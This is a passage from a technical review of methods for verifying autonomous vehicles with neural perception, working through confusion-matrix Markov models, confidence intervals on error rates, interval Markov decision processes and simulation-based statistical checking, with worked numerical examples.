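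In their illustrative confusion matrix, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15 and as an empty sidewalk with probability 3/15. Suppose that the car starts in the first cell at its maximum speed of 10 cells per step. It then has to brake at every one of the next ten steps, because 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 takes it exactly to cell 56. The label "other object" also makes the car slow down, so it does no harm until the last step. The probability of stopping in the right place is

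(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

The paper prints this result as 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. With a classifier that is right two times out of three, the car stops correctly less than one time in eleven. The probability of stopping correctly is higher when the car starts at a lower speed, because it has more opportunities to recover from an error.

Badithela and colleagues also used the chain to compare classifiers with different recall (the share of pedestrians that the classifier finds) and precision (the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct). Developers of safety-critical systems usually favour recall. In the example, higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also to stop when there was none. Maximising only one of the two measures could not meet both requirements.

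An ordinary confusion matrix has two weaknesses when used for an object detector on a real road. It combines results for objects at all distances, although a pedestrian 10 m away is much easier to detect than one at 80 m. It also counts every object separately. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) propose a fix for each in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Systems*.

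A distance-parametrised matrix is a series of matrices, one for each range of distances. As the car approaches the crosswalk, the Markov chain switches from one matrix to the next. The model can therefore represent a detector that often misses distant pedestrians but rarely misses close ones, instead of applying one average error rate at every distance.

A proposition-labelled matrix replaces the class of each object with statements about the scene, such as "there is a pedestrian in this range". If five people are crossing together and the detector finds four of them, an ordinary matrix records a miss. The proposition-labelled matrix counts the image as correct, because the car would stop anyway. When an analysis multiplies an ordinary matrix's probabilities for several objects, it also relies on the assumption that the detector misses each one independently. The proposition-labelled matrix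 avoids this assumption for members of a group.

Each label is a set of statements about which classes of object are present, so two classes give four labels: pedestrians only, obstacles only, both, or neither. Ten classes give 1,024 labels and a confusion matrix with more than a million entries. A designer therefore has to restrict the statements to those that affect the car's decisions.

Badithela and colleagues computed both matrices for YOLOv3, an earlier relative of the detector in Cleaveland and colleagues' braking study, using the public driving data set nuScenes. Both gave less conservative estimates of the car's safety than the ordinary matrix did. The study assumes that only the car moves and that the detector places every object at the correct distance.

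### Choosing a controller that allows for the errors

All these analyses start from an existing controller. A controller designed for perfect perception treats every estimate as true, although some are more reliable than others. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that uses the error probabilities to design the controller.

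The first stage of DeepDECS measures how much to trust each estimate. The engineer chooses a few quick checks on the network, such as whether its confidence is at least 80% and whether small changes to the input leave the output unchanged. Two checks can pass or fail in four combinations, and DeepDECS calculates a separate confusion matrix for each combination. In the experiments, estimates were more accurate when more checks passed.

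In the second stage, the engineer supplies a Markov chain that models the system with perfect perception, and a program adds the perception errors to it. The chain's unknown parameters represent the controller's choices. The third stage searches for parameter values that meet the requirements, using a probabilistic model checker to evaluate the candidates.

The main example is a mobile robot that travels between waypoints and might collide with another moving vehicle. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to proceed or wait. The robot must complete its journey without a collision with probability at least 0.9. It should also be as safe and as fast as possible, but these goals conflict because waiting takes time. DeepDECS therefore returns a set of Pareto-optimal controllers, none of which can be made safer without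 becoming slower.

To see how the checks help, suppose that the network's predictions of a clear path are wrong 2% of the time when both checks pass and 20% of the time when both fail. A robot that proceeds only when both checks pass completes five stretches without a collision with probability 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904, which just meets the requirement. If it proceeds through five stretches where both checks fail, the probability is only 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. A controller that ignores the checks cannot distinguish these cases, so it must either always wait or always proceed when the network predicts a clear path.

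The network in the robot example receives five numbers that describe the other vehicle's position and motion, not an image. Calinescu and colleagues also tested DeepDECS in simulation on a system that keeps the driver of a partly automated car attentive. A DeepDECS guarantee depends on the measured error rates, so it may no longer hold if the network changes. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method to measure the errors of an updated network and calculate a new controller while the robot is in use.

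### Errors that occur together

The main objection to these methods is that they multiply error probabilities from one step to the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the labelled images are independent samples from a distribution that stays the same over time. The Markov chain therefore draws each error independently of those in earlier frames.

Suppose that a car's detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and that the car hits the pedestrian if the detector misses them in three consecutive frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But if low sun causes every miss and stays in the picture for all three frames, the probability is 0.1. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, although a collision is 100 times more likely in the second.

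The same objection applies to the taxiing aircraft. The most likely route to a heading error in two steps requires the estimates "centre" and "left" twice in a row, which has a probability of 0.2560 × 0.0363 ≈ 0.009 in the model. If the same tyre mark could cause both errors, the probability might be as high as 0.036, the smaller of the two factors.

Assuming independent errors can also make a system look less safe than it is. The car that starts at 10 cells per step has to brake at every step, so a single "empty" label prevents it from stopping correctly. If the classifier gave the same label to a particular pedestrian in every frame, the car would stop correctly with probability 10/15 ≈ 0.67, compared with 0.089 under independence. Correlated errors make an accident more likely than the model predicts when it takes several errors in a row, and less likely when one error is enough. An engineer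 therefore can't correct for them with a fixed safety margin.

Finer states remove some of the correlation. The probability of an error may vary widely within a strip 3.2 m wide, and an aircraft near the edge of a strip is likely to still be near that edge in the next frame. Dividing the strip gives these positions separate entries in the table. Finer strips also distinguish harmless errors from larger ones. With 3.2 m strips, an estimate of 1.5 m for an aircraft at 1.7 m counts as a wrong strip, just like an estimate of 0 m. But glare can occur at any position, so dividing the taxiway into smaller cells will not separate images with glare from those without it.

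Separate tables for different conditions can do this. Suppose that there is glare on 10% of journeys, and that the detector misses 91% of pedestrians in glare and 1% otherwise. Its average miss rate is still 10%. Treating the two conditions separately, the probability of three misses in a row is

0.1 × 0.91³ + 0.9 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.075

which is 75 times the value from the single table. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a table and a Markov chain for each environmental condition in this way. If the condition can change during a journey, an analyst can instead add it to the state, with its own probabilities of starting and ending. Adding glare in this way doubles the number of states.

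Using separate tables for each condition accounts only for correlation caused by labelled conditions. Each table still treats its own errors as independent, although two frames in the same glare may share a reflection on the same wet patch. Analysts can estimate the remaining correlation from recorded drives, which preserve the order of the images. If the detector misses 10% of pedestrians overall but 90% of those it missed in the previous frame, the probability of three misses in a row is about 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The analyst can include this correlation by making the previous error part of the state, but estimating the new probabilities requires labelled sequences, which a collection of separate images such as the one in the taxiing study cannot provide.

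## Confidence intervals on the error probabilities

The probabilities in a probabilistic abstraction are estimated from a finite set of images, so they would be uncertain even if the network's errors in successive frames were independent. In the taxiing data, the network output "left" for 211 of the 1,972 images in which the aircraft pointed right, a rate of 10.7%. Another 1,972 images from the same taxiway could easily have given 9.5% or 12%.

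More images would reduce this uncertainty but would not show how the network's accuracy varies inside each discretised state. The table has one row for each strip of taxiway 3.2 m wide. If the network is right 95% of the time along one side of a strip and 60% along the other, the table might give 78% for the entire strip. An aircraft that keeps to the worse side is then in more danger than the Markov chain suggests.

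### An interval for the taxiing aircraft

To account for the limited number of images, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a probabilistic model checker. FACT takes the counts from the confusion matrix, the safety requirement, a confidence level, and the Markov chain with an unknown in place of each measured probability. It returns a confidence interval for the probability that the aircraft breaks the requirement.

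A hand calculation shows the idea. The most likely route to a heading error in two moves, through the estimates "centre" and "left" twice in a row, has a probability that is the product of four measured rates:

0.842 × 0.304 × 0.339 × 0.107 ≈ 0.0093

If the interval for each of the four rates has at most a 1.25% chance of missing the true value, the chance that any of them misses is at most 5%. With the counts from the taxiing data, multiplying the four lower ends gives about 0.69% and multiplying the four upper ends gives about 1.22%, so the risk from this route is between these two values with 95% confidence.

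FACT does this for all routes together, in two stages. It first derives an algebraic formula for the probability of breaking the requirement, with the unknown rates as variables. It then calculates intervals for the rates and searches for the formula's smallest and largest values within them. The computation needed for both stages grows quickly, because every further step adds routes to the formula and the search has to handle all the unknowns at once. PRISM avoids this because it works with fixed numbers and doesn't need the formula.

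Păsăreanu and colleagues allowed two hours per analysis and could not get beyond a horizon of N = 4. Because the step counter in their published model starts at 1, this horizon covers only three moves, just enough for the shortest route off the taxiway. PRISM, by contrast, handled 30 steps in a fraction of a second.

To get even this result, Păsăreanu and colleagues removed the transitions for nine of the 34 entries in the two tables, which are zero because the network never made those errors on the test images. This leaves 17 free unknowns instead of 26. In one comparison, it cut the computing time from 141 seconds to 6 and barely changed the interval. But that comparison covered only the heading requirement at N = 3, or two moves, which is too few for the aircraft to have to act on an estimate made in one of the outer strips.

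The missing entries could matter in those strips. If the aircraft is in the far left strip and the network outputs "right", the controller may steer it off the taxiway. The network never made this error in 398 images from that strip, but a network that made it 0.75% of the time would still have a one in twenty chance of making none in 398 images. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that a proof about the network could rule out these errors, which would justify removing the transitions.

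The intervals were narrower for the aircraft with the run-time guard, although the guard left fewer images to count. The probability that the guard hands over control was so small that its intervals did not grow steadily with the confidence level, and Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the optimisation software could not handle such small numbers. They also tried a newer tool, fPMC, which may scale better, but found it not yet mature enough for their models.

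### Putting the uncertainty into the model

Cleaveland and colleagues put the intervals into the model from the start, instead of deriving a formula and then inserting them. The result is an interval Markov decision process. Unlike a Markov chain, it gives each transition a lowest and a highest probability instead of a single value, and it can allow a choice between several sets of transitions in a state.

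The intervals express the analyst's uncertainty about perception, while nondeterministic choices are useful for modeling the vehicle's motion. If the model records only that a car is between 30 and 31 m from an obstacle, the car's next position may fall in either of two cells. The model allows both without assigning them probabilities.

A model checker can then calculate the lowest probability of staying safe, assuming that every open choice and every unknown probability turns out as badly as the model permits. If lowₖ(s) is the lowest probability of staying safe for k steps from state s, then low₀(s) = 1 for every safe state, low is always 0 for unsafe states, and otherwise

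lowₖ₊₁(s) = smallest possible value of the sum over s′ of P(s, s′) × lowₖ(s′)

The minimum is over all the choices in s and all permitted probabilities that add up to 1. Replacing "smallest" with "largest" gives the highest probability. PRISM supports these calculations directly. Each step only involves the intervals of one state, so the calculations don't need a formula with dozens of unknowns.

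As a small example, imagine a car that avoids a collision if its detector finds the obstacle in at least one of three frames. The engineers know only these ranges:

| Frame | Detection probability | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Near | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

The detector misses all three with probability 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.004 in the best case and 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.036 in the worst case. The car therefore stays safe with a probability between 0.964 and 0.996.

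The model also permits a different probability each time the vehicle returns to the same state. This suits perception because the vehicle will usually return to a slightly different position within the cell, where the true error rate may differ.

### Calculating the intervals

Cleaveland and colleagues consider a detector that either finds an obstacle or doesn't. They divide the vehicle's states into bins, such as ranges of distance to the obstacle, and sort the labelled images by bin. If the detector finds the obstacle in k of the n images in a bin, the measured detection rate is k/n.

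They then calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for each bin. For a permitted error α, its two ends are defined as follows:

- The upper end is the detection probability at which k or fewer detections in n images would have a chance of only α/2.
- The lower end is the detection probability at which k or more detections would have a chance of only α/2.

If k = n, the upper end is 1, and if k = 0, the lower end is 0. Many textbook intervals are approximations that miss the true value more often than stated when n is small or the rate is close to 0 or 1. Cleaveland and colleagues chose the Clopper-Pearson interval because it never misses the true value more often than stated.

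The model is certain to be conservative only if all of its intervals contain the true values. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error α equally among the m bins, as Waite and colleagues do among the regions of their conformal bounds. Each interval then gets the confidence 1 − α/m, for an overall confidence of 1 − α. For 95% overall confidence with 20 bins, each interval gets 1 − 0.05/20 = 99.75%.

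Now suppose that the detector finds the obstacle in all n images of a bin. The measured miss rate is zero, but the interval still permits some misses. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α/2 = 0.00125 gives the largest miss rate in the interval:

q = 1 − 0.00125^(1/n)

If a detector makes no errors on 200 images per bin, the upper confidence bound on its error probability is 3.3%. It might therefore still miss one obstacle in thirty, and the analysis has to allow for that. With 2,000 images per bin, the bound falls to 0.33%.

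### Allowing for variation inside a bin

The Clopper-Pearson interval concerns the average detection probability in a bin. To account for the variation around this average, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a curve to all the images together by logistic regression. The curve gives a smooth estimate of the detection probability at every state. For each bin, they calculate how much it changes:

δ = highest value of the curve in the bin − lowest value of the curve in the bin

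If the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from L to U, the widened interval runs from L − δ to U + δ. It needs the full δ on both sides because the data might come mostly from one end of the bin, so the average could be close to the lowest or the highest true probability.

If the interval contains the true average, then U is at least as large as that average. The highest true probability in the bin exceeds the average by at most the true variation. So if δ is at least the true variation, U + δ is at least the highest true probability. The same reasoning works for the lower end.

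The last step is to combine the perception model with a conservative model of the controller and the dynamics, and to run the model checker. The theorem of Cleaveland and colleagues then states that, with a confidence of at least 1 − α,

lowest modelled probability ≤ true probability of staying safe ≤ highest modelled probability

The theorem assumes that δ doesn't understate how much the detection probability varies within a bin. δ comes from the fitted curve, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that curve's shape is. Cleaveland and colleagues write that the assumption largely held in their experiments and leave its theoretical study to future work.

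A logistic curve in one variable can only rise or fall steadily, so it can't represent a local dip in the detection rate. In a bin 5 m wide, for example, the detector might find the obstacle 90% of the time, except along one metre where a reflection lowers this to 50%. The average is 82%, and with several thousand images the Clopper-Pearson interval might run from 80% to 84%. If the fitted curve changes by only 2 percentage points across the bin, widening the interval by that amount on each side gives 78% to 86%, which excludes the 50%. More images would narrow the interval but still leave out the 50%. Plotting the measured rates in much finer bins could reveal such a dip, if there are enough images.

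The same curve could supply the detection probabilities directly, with the confidence intervals that logistic regression provides. Cleaveland and colleagues tried this and found that the intervals contained the true rates less often than the team wanted. These intervals account for uncertainty about which logistic curve fits best, but not for the possibility that no logistic curve fits.

### Choosing the width of the bins

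Wide bins contain many images, so their Clopper-Pearson intervals are narrow, but the detection probability varies more within them. Narrow bins have little internal variation but few images. There are also more of them, so each gets a smaller share of the permitted error.

A calculation with the detection curve from Cleaveland and colleagues' first experiment shows the effect. In that experiment, the detection probability at a distance of x metres is

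p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35)))

This is 95% at 5 m, 50% at 35 m and 18% at 50 m. Assume that engineers have 7,000 images spread evenly over distances from 0 to 70 m, want an overall confidence of 95%, and fit the curve perfectly. For the bin centred on 35 m, with obstacles detected in half of its images, the intervals are:

| Bin width | Number of bins | Images per bin | Clopper-Pearson interval | δ | Widened interval |
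|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 175 | 40 | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.22 to 0.78 |
| 2 m | 35 | 200 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 10 m | 7 | 1,000 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.79 |

The 2 m bins work best here, though the ideal width would be smaller with ten times as many images. In the 10 m bin, the true probability varies only between 0.38 and 0.62, so the widened interval is more than twice as wide as necessary. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that a better estimate of the variation could reduce this excess.

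The narrowest interval in a single bin doesn't necessarily give the narrowest range for safety, because narrower bins also give the vehicle more states to pass through. An engineer can try several bin widths, but choosing the most favourable result afterwards would weaken the stated confidence unless the engineer chooses the width using separate data.

### An experiment with known detection rates

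In both experiments, the braking car has to stop more than 5 m from the obstacle. The controller brakes only in steps where the detector finds the obstacle. It then calculates two quantities from the distance d and the speed v:

time to collision = d / v

warning index = (d − braking distance) / (v × 2 s)

The braking distance assumes full braking, and the 2 seconds represent a driver's reaction time. The car doesn't brake if both quantities are above their thresholds, brakes lightly if one has reached its threshold, and brakes fully if both have. If the car fails to detect an obstacle, it doesn't brake in that step, whatever the distance.

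In the first experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues replaced the detector with a simulated one that detected the obstacle with probability p(x), so that they knew the true detection rates. The car started 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. They compared their method with simpler ones and checked which of the calculated ranges contained the safety probability observed in simulation.

Their own method did so at every bin width. Clopper-Pearson intervals without the extra δ did so only for very narrow bins, so the widening was necessary. Using only the measured rates, as in the object-detection work of Badithela and colleagues, gave a similar pattern with even narrower ranges. This approach gave a range only because the model of the car's motion leaves some choices open.

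The logistic regression's own intervals gave almost the same result as the true rates. This was expected because the true curve was logistic.

Cleaveland and colleagues also tried adding only part of δ. With 70% of it, the range still contained the observed safety probability. However, the theorem does not apply to the smaller value, and the 70% comes from a case in which the true curve has exactly the shape that the method assumes.

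### The braking car with YOLO11

The second experiment used the simulator CARLA, a version of YOLO11 as the detector and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To measure the detection rates, Cleaveland and colleagues drove the car towards the obstacle 500 times at a constant 6 m/s from about 210 m away. This produced 181,000 labelled detection results. They then let the controller brake in another 500 runs, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s, to measure how often the car crashed.

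The car crashed in 330 of the 500 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the collision probability is 0.62 to 0.70, so the true probability of staying safe is probably between 0.30 and 0.38. To stop in the 45 m available, the car has to decelerate at an average of at least 4.4 m/s² from the start, and each missed detection leaves it less time to brake.

The table compares the methods in the two experiments. Cleaveland and colleagues plot the calculated safety ranges for different bin widths and judge each method by whether its range contains the probability found in simulation.

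| Detection probabilities in the model | Known detection rates | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rates alone | contained only for very narrow bins | never contained |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals | contained only for very narrow bins | contained only for narrow bins |
| Logistic regression's own intervals | almost the same as with the true rates | not contained for narrow bins |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals widened by δ | contained for all widths | contained for all widths |

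For the full method, the calculated range contained the whole interval from 0.30 to 0.38, including the observed rate of 0.34. The measured rates alone failed even with 181,000 results, which would be about 4,300 for every 5 m if spread evenly over 210 m.

An engineer needs a range that is narrow as well as one that contains the true value, since a range from 0 to 1 would always contain it. Cleaveland and colleagues describe their ranges for wider bins as "quite conservative" in the experiment with known rates. The experiments support the claim that the method doesn't overstate safety, but they are weaker evidence that its ranges are narrow enough to approve a good vehicle. A crash rate of two runs in three is also far from the failure rates that matter in practice.

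The number of results may also overstate the amount of evidence. The Clopper-Pearson interval assumes independent images, but each run contributed about 360 results, or one every 0.6 m. If all the frames in each 5 m stretch of a run gave the same result, the 4,300 results in a bin would provide only as much evidence as 500 independent ones. At a detection rate of 50%, with 42 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, the interval would grow from about ±2.5 to ±7 percentage points. Using one randomly chosen frame per run in each bin would avoid this problem but widen the intervals.

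### A probability with a confidence level

In the example with three frames, such an analysis might conclude with 95% confidence that the car stays safe with a probability between 0.964 and 0.996. The 95% describes the procedure, which would give a correct range at least 95% of the time if engineers repeated it with new images.

More images narrow the range, but it doesn't shrink to a single number if the bins stay the same, because δ and the open choices in the motion model remain. The upper end is not evidence that the car is that safe, so the lower end matters when deciding whether to let it drive.

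The confidence level also limits how far the lower end of the interval can be trusted. Suppose an analysis finds, with 95% confidence, that the safety probability is at least 0.9999. In up to 5% of such analyses, the true probability could be lower, possibly by a lot. Someone who needs a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 should therefore ask for much higher confidence too.

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer additional images than proving a much lower error rate. With 20 bins and no misses, 2,000 images per bin are enough to show that the miss rate is at most 0.33%, with an overall confidence of 95%. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% while keeping the 0.33% limit takes about 5,200 images per bin, or 2.6 times as many. Lowering the limit to 0.0033% at 95% confidence takes about 100 times as many images as the original 2,000.

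### More state variables

The braking example is favourable because the detector's performance depends mainly on one variable, the distance. If performance also depends on the angle to the obstacle, the analyst has to divide both variables into bins. With 20 bins per variable, each added variable multiplies the number of bins by 20. Each bin also needs more images, because it gets a smaller share of the permitted error.

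The following table shows how many images it takes to limit the miss rate to 0.33% in every bin with an overall confidence of 95%, even if the detector never misses:

| State variables | Bins | Images per bin | Images in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 2,900 | 1.2 million |
| 3 | 8,000 | 3,800 | 30 million |
| 4 | 160,000 | 4,700 | 750 million |

Dividing the error among the bins accounts for little of this growth. Going from one variable to four multiplies the number of bins by 8,000 but the images per bin by only 2.3. Combining the intervals less cautiously would therefore save little.

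An analyst can save far more by leaving variables out of the perception bins. For example, speed affects the car's stopping distance, but if it has little effect on the image, it can be left out of the detection table and kept in the model of the car's motion. Larger bins also help where the detection rate is nearly constant, such as at very short distances. But both methods require knowing how perception varies. If speed does blur the image, a table without speed gives the wrong rates.

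Model checking also takes more computation as the model grows. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) attributes the difficulty of scaling such analyses largely to the open choices that make a model provably conservative. For each state and step, a Markov chain requires one weighted average, while a model with choices requires computing several and finding the best and worst. The analyst can remove choices by modelling the motion more finely, but that adds states.

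An obstacle detector with a yes-or-no output has only one unknown rate per bin, but a network that estimates position has one for each possible estimate, and the permitted error has to be divided among them all. For the taxiing aircraft, each of the 34 entries in the two tables would get an error of 0.05/34, or about 0.15%. With 398 images from the far left strip, the confidence interval for the probability that the network outputs "right" there would then extend up to 1.8%, although it never did so in the data.

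## Statistical checking in simulation and splitting long missions

An engineer who can't collect enough images to fill a table of error rates can run the whole vehicle in a simulator. In statistical model checking, the engineer specifies a probability distribution over conditions such as starting position, weather and traffic, and samples scenarios from it. For each scenario, the simulator renders the images, the unmodified perception network and controller drive the simulated vehicle, and a program checks the run against the safety requirement. The engineer then uses the share of failed runs to calculate a bound on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level.

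Statistical checking in simulation runs the network itself, so the analysis doesn't have to assume that the network's errors in successive frames are independent, and the network can be of any size. Mitra and colleagues add that simulators can run a vehicle's full software and even its hardware, and that the best ones describe its motion in more detail than verification models do.

### The number of runs

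Let p be the true failure probability and p̂ the share of n independent runs that fail. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the two differ by ε or more:

probability that |p̂ − p| ≥ ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a permitted error δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating p within 0.01 at 95% confidence therefore takes 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 runs. Li and colleagues used the same formula for their perception contracts, but with 1/δ, because they needed only a one-sided bound. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many variables describe the vehicle's state, unlike the number of images needed for a table of error rates.

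A margin of 0.01 is far too coarse for a vehicle that should fail less than once in 10,000 runs. A margin of 0.0001 would take 184 million runs. It is much cheaper to show only that the rate is below the limit, by completing enough runs without any failure. Setting the chance of this, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to δ gives about

n = ln(1/δ) / p

which is 30,000 runs for p = 1/10,000 and 95% confidence.

This test is hard to pass, even for a good vehicle. One that fails once in 20,000 runs comfortably meets the requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a vehicle has to fail less than about once in 580,000 runs. An engineer who wants to allow for one failure has to plan about 47,400 runs from the start.

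Computing time depends on how long each run takes. In a car-following study described below, each run took about 34 seconds on a quad-core computer. At that rate, 30,000 runs take 12 days, and showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes more than three years. More machines would shorten this, but the number of runs needed still grows in proportion to how rare the failure is.

### Describing the scenarios

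The resulting probability applies only to the stated distribution, so someone has to define that distribution precisely. *Scenic* (2020) presents a programming language for this. A Scenic program gives distributions for the features of a scene and for the behaviour of the vehicles and people in it. It can also impose constraints, some of which must always hold and others only with a chosen probability. About 20 lines can describe bumper-to-bumper traffic. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explains that such a program might specify a distribution for the gaps between cars and pick the location at random from all three-lane roads in a city.

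Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications*, use a Scenic program that goes roughly like this in words:

- Place two cars one behind the other on a straight road, with random positions and headings.
- At the intersection, the first car turns left, goes straight or turns right with equal probability.
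- Beyond the intersection, put a box at a random position in an outer lane and give it one of nine colours.

The second car uses a camera to follow the first and must stay between 5 and 15 m behind it. The first car is black, and the second may mistake a black box for it.

The VerifAI toolkit draws scenes from a Scenic program, passes them to a simulator such as CARLA, X-Plane or Webots, and evaluates the runs. According to Mitra and colleagues, engineers have used Scenic and VerifAI on Boeing's taxiing system and on a full-size autonomous car, which they tested in simulation and on the road. A Scenic program can also define an operational design domain, from which an algorithm can learn a run-time monitor.

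A random sample may miss a rare but dangerous condition. Suppose that low sun blinds the camera in one run out of 1,000, and that the car crashes in half of those runs. A sample of 300 runs has a 74% chance of including none of them. The engineer can instead simulate runs with blinding low sun separately and multiply their failure rate by 0.001. This takes far fewer runs but works only for conditions that someone has thought of and whose frequency is known.

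More runs don't test conditions that the simulator cannot render. If it doesn't model how light scatters inside a lens, a million runs will contain no glare of that kind, and the calculated bound will be the same whether or not such glare makes the network fail.

### Searching for failures

Falsification also runs the full system in a simulator, but it looks for failures instead of estimating their probability. The search needs to know how close each run came to failing. If a car must always stay at least τ metres from an obstacle, the safety margin of a run is

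ρ = smallest value of (distance − τ) during the run

A search program varies the starting conditions to make ρ smaller. If ρ falls below zero, the program has found a counterexample that engineers can replay and study.

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is low. Even 30,000 runs without a failure wouldn't justify claiming a rate below one in 10,000, because the program chose the runs instead of drawing them from the stated distribution. For the same reason, finding many failures doesn't show that failures are common.

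With a camera in the loop, the search also has to cover the possible images, which have far too many pixels to vary one by one. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, therefore divide the search between the vehicle and the network:

1. Simulate the vehicle with a perfect image classifier and note the starting conditions from which it is safe.
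2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier but not with the wrong one. This is the region of uncertainty, where the outcome depends on perception.
4. Search for misclassified images from this region, using only the network.
5. Simulate the complete system under the conditions that produced those images, to see whether the errors lead to an accident.

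For example, suppose that the braking car brakes fully when its detector sees the obstacle and not at all otherwise. From 10 m/s, it stops within about 6 m at full braking and about 20 m with the brakes off, because the benchmark's equations slow the car even when it isn't braking. It therefore hits an obstacle closer than 6 m even with perfect perception, and stops before one beyond 20 m even if it sees nothing. At this speed, only images of obstacles between 6 and 20 m away need checking.

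Dreossi and colleagues searched the images by describing each one with three numbers: the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance and the brightness. They generated 1,000 pictures of a car on a desert road, spacing the three values more evenly than random sampling would. AlexNet, an early image classifier, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road but recognise those in either lane. A newer network, Inception-v3, did better overall, but the search found an isolated error among pictures it classified correctly. According to Mitra and colleagues, the method has since worked for driving systems with networks of hundreds of millions of parameters.

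For a vehicle that steers, a classifier that is occasionally wrong can be worse than one that is always wrong, because two errors can cancel out. The method would skip a starting state that is safe when perception is always wrong, even if occasional errors make it unsafe, and so might miss a failure. This is acceptable in a search for bugs but would leave a gap in a proof.

### Cutting a drive into pieces

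Mitra and colleagues note that simulating a single long mission can take hours or days. Much of this work is repetitive, because thousands of runs may begin with the same stretch of road. Yalcinkaya and colleagues therefore simulate the pieces of a drive separately. In the car-following scenario, they first simulate only the straight road and store both cars' positions and headings at the intersection. They repeat this until the distribution of these end states settles, then start the left, straight and right pieces from the stored states.

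The probability that the whole drive is safe is the probability for the first piece, a straight road, times the average for the three pieces that can follow it. The estimates were 1.00 for the straight road and 0.91, 0.90 and 0.88 for the other three. This gives 0.90 for the whole drive, compared with 0.88 from simulating whole drives.

The pieces can only be combined in this way under certain conditions:

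- The requirement must be memoryless, which means that the current state is enough to tell whether the vehicle is violating it. "Stay 5 to 15 m behind the car ahead" is memoryless, but "stop at most once" is not.
- Each piece must start in the states in which safe runs of the previous piece end, and with the same frequencies.
- The stored state must contain everything that affects the rest of the drive.

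The last condition holds only approximately in this study. The six stored numbers leave out the cars' speeds and any information the steering controllers retain from earlier frames. These omissions may matter little here, since both cars have a target speed of 40 km/h, but they would matter for a perception system that tracks objects over time.

Simulating whole drives took six hours and 3.85 times as many steps as simulating the separate pieces, which took a little over two hours. But Yalcinkaya and colleagues stopped each analysis when the distribution of end states had settled, not when the safety probability had reached a given precision. The usual approximation for 95% confidence gives a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points for the 383 short runs and ±2.5 for the 639 long ones. At equal precision, whole drives would take only about 1.5 times as many steps.

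Splitting also shows where the system is weak. In a second study, the drive began with either a wall across half the road or some oil barrels. The estimated probability of staying safe was 0.63 with the wall and 0.94 with the barrels, a difference that would not be visible in a single figure for the whole drive. Splitting also found failures in less than half as many simulation steps as a search over whole drives.

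Splitting a mission can increase the amount of simulation needed to guarantee that failures are rare. Suppose a mission has five equal pieces and must fail less than once in 10,000 runs. If the engineer divides both the permitted failure rate and the permitted 5% chance of a wrong guarantee equally among the pieces, each piece must be shown to fail less than once in 50,000 runs, with 99% confidence. This takes about 230,000 runs of each piece without a failure, or nearly eight times as much simulated driving as the 30,000 whole missions needed without splitting.

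### Using the same runs for many routes

If many routes share the same pieces, an engineer can save more by simulating each piece once and reusing the results. The difficulty is that a car enters an intersection differently after a straight road than after a roundabout. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, handle this with importance sampling, which gives each stored run the weight

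how often the previous piece ends in this run's starting state / how often the stored runs start there

For example, suppose that half of the stored intersection runs start slowly and 1% of these fail, while the other half start fast and 9% fail. The plain average is 5%. If 80% of cars leave the previous road fast, the fast runs get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the slow ones 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted failure rate is then

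0.5 × 1.6 × 9% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1% = 7.4%

This only works if the two distributions overlap. If no stored run starts fast, no choice of weights can reveal how fast cars behave.

Pomalapally and colleagues also drop the condition that the requirement be memoryless. For "stop at most once", a small monitor records whether the car has stopped never, once or more than once. The analysis calculates how each piece of road changes the monitor's state and passes the result to the next piece. The controller must still choose its actions based on the current state alone.

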